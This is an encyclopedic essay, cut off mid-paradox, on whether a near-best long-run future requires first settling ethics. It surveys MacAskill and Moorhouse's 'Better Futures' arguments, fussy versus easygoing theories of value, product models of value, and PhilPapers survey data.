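# Whether a good long-run future requires solving ethics first

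## The argument that a good long-run future needs a solved ethics

Moral philosophers use "the long-run future" to mean everything that may happen to humanity and its successors over the coming centuries, and perhaps over millions of years. Much of the writing about it concerns survival. A smaller body of work asks how good the future would be if humanity survives. Some philosophers think humanity cannot reach a future close to the best available without first settling what is valuable, because a small moral mistake, repeated across a whole civilisation, could prevent most of what it might have achieved. Others think people can get there with ethics unsettled, through partial agreement, compromise or a sound way of finding out what is valuable as they go.

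In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), a post on the blog Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens begins with the claim that to achieve the best possible future "we must know what that future looks like", and so "we need to solve ethics".

### Bliss or rich lives

Suppose that a civilisation controls the resources of many star systems. It could use them to build an enormous number of beings that only feel continuous bliss, or to support a much smaller population of people who live long and varied lives, with friendship, art, hard work and some disappointment. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse. He calls the blissful beings "happiness machines" and shows that how we should judge them depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious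 experience makes a life go well, so for them the rich human lives waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. For someone who thinks that knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good in themselves, the happiness machines lack almost everything that matters.

A separate dispute is how to weigh the number of lives against their quality. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a vast number of modest lives can be better than a small number of excellent ones. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive threshold, so a future full of happy but very short lives could be worse than one with no lives at all. Even people who agree that pleasure is good can disagree about what to maximise. The essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term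 Future* warns that maximising pleasure will probably not maximise the number of happy lives.

Doctors and aid workers rarely need to settle which theory of wellbeing is right, because health, money and education help people on nearly all of them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's series, argues that this agreement will probably break down as people get enough of these useful things and turn to what they want for its own sake. A society able to design new kinds of minds could design lives for pure pleasure or for satisfied preferences, and the further it went, the less the two kinds of life would resemble each other.

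Anyone who plans for the far future takes a side between moral views, even if they don't mean to. If two sides split the star systems evenly and each counts value in proportion to resources, each gets half of what it could have had, though bargaining might do better. Letting everyone live as they please could, on the total view, lose most of the available value, because people who pursue their own good have little reason to create many more people. Leaving the star systems untouched would please some environmentalists, but other people would see it as a huge loss. MacAskill concludes that there is often no safe option, meaning no choice that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

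### The branch of ethics at issue

The dispute over happiness machines belongs to the theory of value, or axiology, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes as chiefly concerned with what things are good, and how good they are. What people ought to do is a separate question, since two people might agree about which future is best but disagree about whether it would be wrong to lie or coerce to bring it about. For this reason, *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* adds in a footnote that "solving axiology" may be the more accurate phrase. A *settled account of value* is an answer to what makes outcomes better or worse that is complete and secure enough to identify the best achievable futures.

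Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Moral antirealists deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts them into three camps. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that to call theft wrong is to voice disapproval of it. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are attempts to state truths but always fail, which is how an atheist regards claims about God. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that these depend on us. The encyclopedia illustrates this dependence with a diamond's price of $1,000, which would change if everyone thought the diamond worth more, whereas the diamond consists of carbon whatever people believe.

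The question still matters to an antirealist, who thinks there is no independent truth about value for humanity to discover. An antirealist can still care how the future goes and can be wrong about what they would want if they thought harder. MacAskill therefore suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". An antirealist hedonist would then ask whether they would still want the star systems full of bliss if they knew all the relevant facts, had corrected their mistakes in reasoning and had thought about it for as long as they liked.

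The translation keeps the uncertainty, since few people know what they would want after such reflection. But it also means that different people may have different answers, so there may be no single future that "humanity" is looking for, and that someone has to say which process of reflection counts as ideal. For a realist, the difficulty is instead that we could all be mistaken about ethical facts, because they do not depend on our opinions.

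### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

To say that a moral mistake would remove "most" of a future's value, we need a way to measure that value. MacAskill fixes two points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, scores 0. A *best feasible future* scores 1. This is a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the probability of a better one is only about one in ten thousand. It need not be perfect, and it varies with the moral view, so a hedonist's best feasible future may look nothing like a Christian's or an environmentalist's.

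A gamble then gives every future in between its number. Take some future *F* and compare it with a lottery that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 the lottery is better, and when *p* is close to 0 the guarantee of *F* is better. At some probability the two are exactly as good as each other, and that probability is the value of *F*:

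A future *F* has value *v(F) = p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

The arithmetic agrees, since the lottery's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*.

Let *F* be the smaller civilisation of rich human lives, and suppose that a best feasible future would contain a thousand times as many lives of the same quality. Two people can agree on every fact about *F* and still value it very differently. Someone who thinks value grows in direct proportion to the number of such lives must score *F* at 0.001, which makes a guarantee of *F* no better than a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling, and that *F* almost reaches it, might judge the lottery as good as *F* only when the chance of the best future rises to 95%, which puts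 *F* at 0.95.

MacAskill marks two thresholds on the scale. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so moving from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.10 to 0.20. Futures worse than extinction fall below 0.

The definitions have the uncomfortable implication that any future short of mostly great, however pleasant, is worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. The gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. MacAskill admits that this makes it far from obvious that many attractive futures fall short of mostly great. A person can also think the gamble is preferable while believing that imposing such a risk on others would be very wrong.

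The scale rests on four assumptions about the relation "better than", which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: for any future ranked between the best and extinction, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.
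- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

Completeness is the easiest assumption to doubt, and MacAskill calls it a "very substantive assumption". Someone who thinks bliss and rich human lives are too different to compare cannot value them on a single numerical scale.

Moorhouse, answering questions in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, warned against picturing a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best as barren. Our own world with all its suffering removed might be worth about that little, and the joy and discovery in it would be real. A "good" future can therefore mean one that is wonderful by present standards or one that achieves much of what was possible. The argument for solving ethics first concerns the value lost in a future that is good only in the first sense.

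### Three strengths of "solved"

People who say that ethics must be solved may have quite different achievements in mind.

The most demanding is a **complete ranking**, a theory that orders every possible future and specifies how much better each is than the next. It would include every tradeoff, such as how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of friendship, or how many short lives would be as good as one long one. The scale above requires such a ranking to exist, at least for a given moral view, but doesn't require anyone to know it. If some futures are incomparable, nobody could have a complete ranking.

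**Recognition** requires less knowledge, only enough to tell a near-best future from one that falls short. This would amount to a settled account of value even if every question about how to rank mediocre futures stayed open. For example, someone could settle whether happiness machines belong in a near-best future without deciding which of two dull civilisations is worse.

With a **trusted method**, people do not have the answer but have good reason to believe that their way of looking for it will deliver one. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future requires getting many hard philosophical questions right, and listed five ways in which that might happen as AI develops. Only one consists of answering the questions in advance and programming the answers into AI. The others put a method in place of the answers:

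- people come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematics, and build that understanding into AI;
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from humans;
- humanity halts technological progress before settling space and reflects for thousands or millions of years;
- AI systems that stay open to correction by their users protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have worked it out.

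Dai thought it hard to reach any of these without something going wrong on the way.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the case for solving ethics first runs as follows.

1. Few of the futures that humanity might reach are mostly great.
2. Which futures those are depends on moral questions that people dispute.
3. Nobody hits a narrow target without aiming at it.
4. Aiming at a target requires knowing what it is, and here that means having a settled account of value.
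5. Some choices that shape the whole long-run future will soon become irreversible.
6. So humanity needs a settled account of value before it makes those choices.

A writer can accept much of this argument without accepting its conclusion. MacAskill defends the claim that the target is narrow and thinks that people would have to aim at it. But he also thinks that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing now to one vision of them would be a great mistake.

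The claim that few futures are mostly great rests largely on how many separate things could each go wrong and spoil the rest. Those who reject it hold an *easygoing* view, on which many futures come close to the best. The opposite view, that few do, is called *fussy*. An easygoing liberal might say that a future has most of the value it could have once people are prosperous and free to live as they like. When a commenter distinguished a pretty good future from an optimal one, Dai conceded that there is a significant chance that we "just get lucky" and the philosophy needed for a pretty good future turns out not to be so hard.

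One reply to step 2 is that the moral disputes are shallower than they look. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* contains this reply, although it opens with a demand for a solution to ethics. Dickens expects that discovering facts, for instance about consciousness, will eventually remove almost all moral disagreement. If that is right, humanity faces a long research programme with an answer at the end, and "dispute" is the wrong word for it.

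Step 3 looks like common sense, and Forethought agrees that reaching a narrow target with nobody aiming at it would be "an extraordinary coincidence" unless something explained it. In other cases, something does. Flight evolved more than once in animals without anyone trying to produce it, and trade has made the world rich although most traders sought only their own gain. Perhaps people who pursue their own good, or who gather knowledge because it is useful, will produce what is valuable as a by-product. In the same essay, Forethought also points out that a narrow target doesn't prove humanity will miss it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

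Most objections are to step 4. One is that people can make improvements by comparing the available options with the present, without knowing what the best outcome is. A participant in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* argued for something like this, preferring to improve society's ability to move towards better futures over aiming for a small, distant target. The participant also cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* describes cases in which the nearest improvement leads away from the best outcome. Others reply that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing on why, that there are reasonable ways to act under *moral uncertainty* (being unsure which moral theory is right), or that a minority who know the target could trade with everyone else to reach it. How well these replies work depends on how strong a sense of "solved" is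 meant. The replies need to refute the more plausible requirement that people be able to recognize the target, since aiming at it doesn't require a complete ranking.

Step 5 is a claim about timing. Its defenders expect *value lock-in*, where one set of values controls the future and is very hard to change afterwards. They point to decisions such as who may claim the resources of space. A critic can doubt that such decisions are near, or accept that they are and try to keep them reversible.

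Someone who accepts all five steps may still resist the conclusion by arguing that we need a trusted method for answering ethical questions rather than the answers themselves. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, names this idea. A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future contains, much as lost travellers can sensibly head for high ground before they know where to go. Dai's worry applies here too, because working out what makes a method of philosophical reasoning trustworthy is itself a philosophical problem, which humanity might have to solve early.

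## How one moral mistake could cost most of a future's value

The case for solving ethics first begins with the claim that few of the futures humanity might reach are mostly great, meaning worth at least half as much as a best feasible future. War, tyranny and poverty are obvious ways for a future to fall short. But Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, that even a rich, free and happy civilisation could lose most of the value it might have achieved, and that its people might never notice.

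Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made a related argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined powerful minds that share almost everything people care about but each lack one element. One without boredom might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. One that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had found the perfect lover without meeting anyone. Another might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thought that any one of these losses would empty the future of value, but that some other losses would not.

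He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he didn't expect one to arise by itself, because evolution gave humans a taste for novelty that other minds need not share. He thought most possible minds would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

*On the fragility of values* contains two replies to Yudkowsky. The first is that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, so an agent pursuing the right values and some unrelated goal could still produce a good world. Yudkowsky can accept this, since all his examples leave something out. The second is that a thing can be plentiful even though nobody is trying to maximise it, as carbon dioxide is today. This is more awkward for him, because minds that place no value on friendship in itself might still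 form friendships if these were useful, though they would have no reason to form more than were useful.

Yudkowsky's examples require a mind whose values differ from ours, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill start with people who have ordinary human values and get most of what they want.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, people bargain instead of fighting, and the natural environment has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. An easygoing liberal would consider this future at least mostly great.

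Moorhouse and MacAskill's first reason for doubt is historical. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Prevailing moral beliefs, not a shortage of resources, kept these practices going, and often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. People who don't care about animals can usually point to a different catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can cite more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans can cite the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think that most of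 humanity follows the wrong faith or none.

The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The people on it disagree about what is wrong with the world, so they cannot all be right, and some of the flaws they see might disappear as people become richer and better informed. But the list shows that most members of a society can live comfortably alongside something that many thoughtful people consider a disaster.

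### Four mistakes that people might not notice

Common-sense utopia might be too small. On the total view, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that never left the solar system, so people in a utopia that stayed there would have lost almost all the value they could have created. They would have little reason to notice, because extra people around distant stars would not make their own lives any better.

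A very large civilisation could make the opposite mistake by filling galaxies with lives of modest quality. This would achieve little if a variable-value theory is correct. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, describes these theories as resembling the total view for small populations and the average view, on which only the average level of wellbeing counts, for large ones. The length of lives matters as well. If each extra century adds less to a person's lifetime wellbeing than the one before, then on the total view a few extremely long-lived people would use resources that could have supported far more wellbeing in shorter lives.

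These worries about size assume that it is good to create happy people. *Population Ethics* also covers person-affecting views, which deny that we have any reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. Someone who holds such a view could leave the other galaxies empty without regret, but would still have to worry about how the people who do exist live and who counts as a person.

That second worry leads to digital beings, which may one day greatly outnumber biological ones. If humans own them and can treat them like any other software, their lives could be much worse than they might have been, even if they never suffered. Owning a being with moral status might be wrong in itself, even if it enjoyed its work. If death is bad in itself, and switching such a being off kills it, there would be killing on an enormous scale. But giving digital beings full rights, including the vote,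 could also be dangerous, because their numbers could grow so fast that they soon controlled most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

Society could get this wrong even if many people knew the right answer. They might not care enough to act on it, or a majority might outvote them. Owners of digital beings could also persuade themselves that these beings are mere tools, perhaps with help from AI advisers that developers had trained in a biased way.

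People could also build their civilisation on the wrong theory of wellbeing. Happiness machines are one example. Another is the theory that wellbeing consists in getting what you want. If that theory is wrong, engineers who followed it might fill the universe with beings that have every desire satisfied but feel hardly any pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare theories of wellbeing to curves that pass through the same few points but can be very far apart elsewhere. Philosophers fit the theories to judgements that most of us share about ordinary lives, but the theories can still differ greatly about other kinds of lives.

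Future people might also redesign their own desires, or their children's, so that they were content with very little. Asking whether they were satisfied would then reveal almost nothing about how much they had lost.

Finally, people could divide up space badly. The first waves of settlement might capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and if star systems are easy to defend, later arrivals may be unable to take them. A rule of first come, first served could give most of the universe to the few people most willing and able to grab it. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share sounds fairer, but if trade were limited, many shares would stay with people who had no use for them or would use them to do harm.

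Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that there are many more ways to go wrong. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or it might care too little about people who live later. Suppose that from 2100 people count each year for 2% less than the year before. They would accept one unit of benefit straight away in exchange for losing half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards, because the discounted losses add up to only about 0.44 units. Over a million years the undiscounted loss is almost 500,000 units. (The essay has a similar example with losses that begin in 2250, but at 2% a year those losses would slightly outweigh the gain.)

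A society could not protect itself just by worrying more about moral error, because it might become so meddling and risk-averse that it destroyed the freedom and openness that moral progress needs.

### Multiplying or averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one mistake could remove most of a future's value, even when everything else goes well, because that value comes from multiplying the future's good features together. They compare such a future to a person who has close friends, plenty of money and good health apart from severe chronic pain. This person is only one problem away from one of the best lives possible today, but their wellbeing might be closer to that of someone with a middling life than to that of the best-off people.

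Suppose that a future has *N* important features, each with a score *x* between 0 for complete failure and 1 for complete success. The value of the future is then

*V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N*.

If six features have scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021, almost entirely because of the single score of 0.03.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the scores are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Because the scores are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. Each mean is one half, so the mean value of a future with *N* features is (1/2)^*N*. For five features that is 1/32, or about 0.03.

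A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. The future at the 99.9th percentile, used here to represent a best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. The mean future is worth about 7% of that amount.

Suppose now that we average the same five scores instead of multiplying them.

| Five independent features | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
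| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Mean as a share of the 99.9th percentile | 7% | 58% |
| Chance of at least half the value of the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

Mostly-great futures go from very rare to normal when we average the scores instead of multiplying them. This changes little if we use the official definition of a best feasible future, the 99.99th percentile. The mean future then achieves about 5% of the best feasible future's value if we multiply the scores and 55% if we average them.

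Both columns describe the same futures, with the same rates of success and failure. They differ only in how goods combine to determine a future's value, which is a disputed question in ethics. Judging whether the target is narrow therefore requires taking a position on that question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future of happy and free clones, which they think could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. Suppose the clones' world scores 1 on four features and 0 on diversity. Its value is 0 if we multiply the scores and 0.8 if we average them. Neither answer is obviously right for every set of goods. On the total view, some multiplication is unavoidable, because total wellbeing is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, and a failure on either one ruins the total. Friendship and beauty are different, because many people would think a great deal of friendship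 is still worth having in a future with no art.

The result also depends on the model's other assumptions. The choice of five features is only an illustration. With two features the mean future is worth 0.25, and with ten it is worth less than 0.001. The assumption that a score near 0 is as likely as a score near 1 matters more. If every score fell between 0.8 and 1, the mean future would be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and most futures would be mostly great, even though the scores still multiply. Multiplication makes mostly great futures rare only if people are likely to fail badly on at least one feature. The historical examples suggest that such failures are common, even when people think that things are going well.

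### Which theories make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that does not use the product model. It sorts theories of value into fussy and easygoing ones. To test a theory, consider the ways the future might go if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. If mostly-great futures are very unlikely, with a probability below about 1%, the theory is fussy. (The five-feature model just qualifies, at about 0.6%, when the 99.99th percentile sets the standard.)

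On a *linear* view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources that people use. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the remaining galaxies to very good use.

To achieve a mostly great future, people have to both reach the galaxies and use them well. If a civilisation used 70% of the available resources, and used them 70% as efficiently as possible, it would achieve 49% of the possible value (0.7 × 0.7) and just miss being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that hardly any uses of resources would come close to 70% efficiency. They expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, like wealth or citations to scientific papers, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others.

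Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence about experience is suggestive at best. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of bliss from his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that both were probably exaggerating. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this relies on people's memories and their ability to put intensity into numbers. The better argument is that human brains are all very similar, and nobody knows how good the experiences of a quite different mind might be.

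Many people will find linear views hard to believe. Compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction. On a scale where the best future is worth 1, the gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009. Common-sense utopia is limited to our solar system, so on a linear view it must be worth less than an ideal Milky Way, which is worth one 20-billionth. The gamble is therefore worth more than 180,000 times as much as the guarantee.

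Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most *bounded* views, on which value cannot rise above some ceiling, are still fussy. Bounded views seem to avoid fussiness because a civilisation can make up for using its resources wastefully by having a great many of them, or can come close to the ceiling while still small.

Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and if so it very likely contains many other civilisations. Let *W* be the good that exists elsewhere, let *h* be the good that humanity adds, and let *f* be a curve that rises more and more slowly towards the ceiling. When *h* is tiny compared with *W*, humanity's contribution is

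*f(W + h) − f(W) ≈ f′(W) × h*,

where *f′(W)*, the slope of the curve at *W*, is a fixed number. Doubling *h* doubles the contribution. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so a view of this kind is linear in practice, and fussy for the same reasons. The conclusion depends on cosmology. If we were alone in a small universe, *W* would be zero and humanity could come close to the ceiling by itself.

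One can avoid this by capping the value of the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. But such views are odd in another way, because they can favour an option that anyone who cares about the total would rank lower. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 units. Option A adds 1 unit either way, for a total of 1 or 11. Option B adds 11.1 units if the rest is worth 0 and destroys 8.9 if it is worth 10, for a total of 11.1 or 1.1. B's higher and lower totals are each 0.1 units better than A's. But if humanity's contribution cannot count for more than 2 units, B is worth half of 2 minus half of 8.9, or −3.45, while A is worth 1. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as a serious problem.

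A difference-making view also needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. A simple formula shows how much depends on the rule. Measure goods and bads in units of one star system's worth of common-sense utopia, and let

*v(x) = x / (1 + |x|)*.

The function *v* rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1 and gives common-sense utopia exactly one half, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great. If a future has *g* units of good and *b* units of bad, one can count them separately, as *v(g) + v(−b)*, or jointly, as *v(g − b)*. About 10²² stars are within humanity's possible reach.

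| Good units | Bad units | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² − 1 | 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² − 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | almost 1 |

If we count goods and bads separately, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. That is the same proportion as a few millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. A million bad systems, still only one in 10¹⁶, would make the future barely better than extinction. If the worst futures are more bad than the best ones are good, as many people believe, even smaller amounts of bad would have the same effects.

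Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that a view that counts goods and bads jointly is easygoing, but they have several objections to it. Suppose a future contained a million galaxies of bad things, balanced exactly by enough galaxies of good things that the whole was no better than extinction. On this view, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. It seems strange that so small a change could make so large a difference.

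If there is a limit to how bad a future can be, then in a world close to that limit, people who count jointly could accept a coin flip between vastly more suffering and enough good to make up for existing suffering. If there is no such limit, they may have to favour extinction. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, an illustrative figure from the essay, then a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst would cancel out an otherwise certain best.

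These objections have force, but the bounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find least implausible does not look much better. It counts goods and bads separately and sets no limit on how bad things can get. A reader could easily take the last two rows of the table as a reason to reject separate counting, rather than as a discovery that nearly perfect futures are nearly worthless. The argument shows that every simple theory has some implication that is hard to accept, including the theories with an easy target. How to weigh bounded views against linear ones while unsure which is correct is a further problem.

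MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view that gives weight to variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, begins by comparing two worlds with the same vast number of people. In one, people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Almost every standard theory ranks the world of copies higher, because everyone in it is at least as happy as the happiest person in the other, but MacAskill thinks this ranking is wrong.

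*The Saturation View* compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience adds light at its own point and just around it, but adds less the more light is already there. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones, which are counted separately. A universe of identical blissful minds would light up only one small spot, so even someone who thinks that bliss is the only good could lose almost all of the future's value by creating the same bliss repeatedly. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom is similar. In a follow-up to the paper, MacAskill agreed with readers that the case for variety was not new.

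The ceiling on value does not clearly make this view easygoing. MacAskill assumes by default that each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, and that near-copies keep adding almost their full value until there are very many of them. A hundred billion human lives might therefore leave most of that range uncovered.

### Doubts about the numbers

The product model treats the features of a future as independent, but they probably aren't. A civilisation that thinks hard about the treatment of digital beings is likely to think hard about wellbeing too. If the five features were perfectly correlated and always had the same score, a future's value would be that score to the fifth power. The mean future would then be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, although no feature would be any better on average, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great instead of 1.6%. Even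 then, most futures would be far from the best. Features can also conflict. For example, a society could destroy its own freedom by guarding too anxiously against moral error, raising one score while lowering another. Such conflicts make high scores on every feature rarer than they would be if the features were independent.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since every score lies between 0 and 1. A better version would let one feature, such as the quality of the average life, run from −1 to 1 and keep the other four between 0 and 1. Only one feature can be negative, because two negative scores would multiply to give a positive one. The mean future is then worth 0, and mostly-great futures become rarer, so the claim that the target is narrow still holds. But raising the other scores no longer always improves the future, because adding more people to a world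 where most lives are miserable makes it worse.

In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unlikely or unimportant. In unpublished work, MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering should get four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

All these figures also depend on any two futures being comparable, which is open to doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views that deny this, without calling them unreasonable. They note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some theories with incomparable outcomes still allow numerical measurement.

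Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the saturation view, but its objection applies to any attempt to calculate the value of the far future from outside. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life and arguing about the results. A philosopher who ranks possible futures today has to guess what people will discover in them, and is likely to build a formula that reproduces the philosopher's own intuitions. MacAskill comes close to admitting this when he describes his colour wheel as mathematics chosen to give the results he wants. If the criticism is right, nobody can yet know how many futures are mostly great, though it doesn't follow that many are.

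Common-sense utopia also sounds wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it seems bizarre to prefer a gamble that offers a slim chance of something better and otherwise ends in extinction, but they suspect this intuition is misleading. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then adjust once they get it and want something else. For the same reason, we might think an ideal society is close, but keep finding more to want as we approached it. But people who adjust to whatever they have would see room for improvement even in a near-best future, so their dissatisfaction would be poor evidence that much was still missing.

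If a theory implies that common-sense utopia is worth less than a billionth of the best future, someone who trusts their first reaction can therefore take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

Moorhouse has conceded part of this point. In the discussion thread, he warned against picturing low-scoring futures as barren and blamed a "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill present their numbers. He added that the good in such a future could far exceed everything humanity has achieved so far. The number is low because it is a fraction of the value of a best feasible future, which may be immense. It shows how far a future falls short of that best one, and someone living in common-sense utopia could accept the number and still be very glad to be there.

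## How far ethics is from settled, and whether reflection would settle it

How close common-sense utopia comes to the best feasible future depends on ethical questions that moral philosophers have not settled. In late 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions about their views, and 1,785 finished. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards the main positions in ethics. Some chose more than one position on the first two questions.

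| Question | Share of philosophers |
|---|---|
| What makes actions right? | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | a list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, good experiences 13% |
| Moral realism or antirealism? | realism 62%, antirealism 26% |
| Is eating meat permissible in ordinary circumstances? | yes 48%, no 45% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Deontologists think some actions are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, and virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. The three groups could still agree about which future is best and disagree only about what people may do to bring it about. The split over wellbeing matters more here because it is the dispute about happiness machines. Just over half of the philosophers favour a list of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship,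 but that view leaves open what belongs on the list and how much each item counts.

Between the survey's 2009 round and the later one, support for moral realism among philosophers at comparable departments who chose a single answer rose from 56% to 60%, support for consequentialism fell from 24% to 21%, and support for virtue ethics stayed at 18%. Philosophers who took part both times had mostly kept their views. But even their judgements about simple cases were not entirely stable. The share who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already considered pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

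Fewer than a quarter of those invited finished the survey, and it leans heavily towards one tradition of philosophy. We also can't learn from a survey whether these people would agree if they had much longer to think.

### The mere addition paradox

Some moral disputes might end if people knew more. For example, whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one seems to be a factual question, although nobody knows how to answer it. But in some disputes in population ethics, people already have all the relevant facts and still disagree.

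The best-known example is the mere addition paradox, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a life at 1 is barely worth living. The paradox compares three populations.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
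| B | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 people at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 |
| C | 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | 3 |

B seems better than A because the original ten people are all slightly better off and the thousand extra people have lives worth living, if only just. (In Parfit's own version, the original people gain nothing, and he claims only that adding the others does not make things worse.) C seems better than B because the ten best-off people lose 98 units each, or 980 altogether, but the other thousand gain 2 each, or 2,000 altogether, and the inequality disappears.

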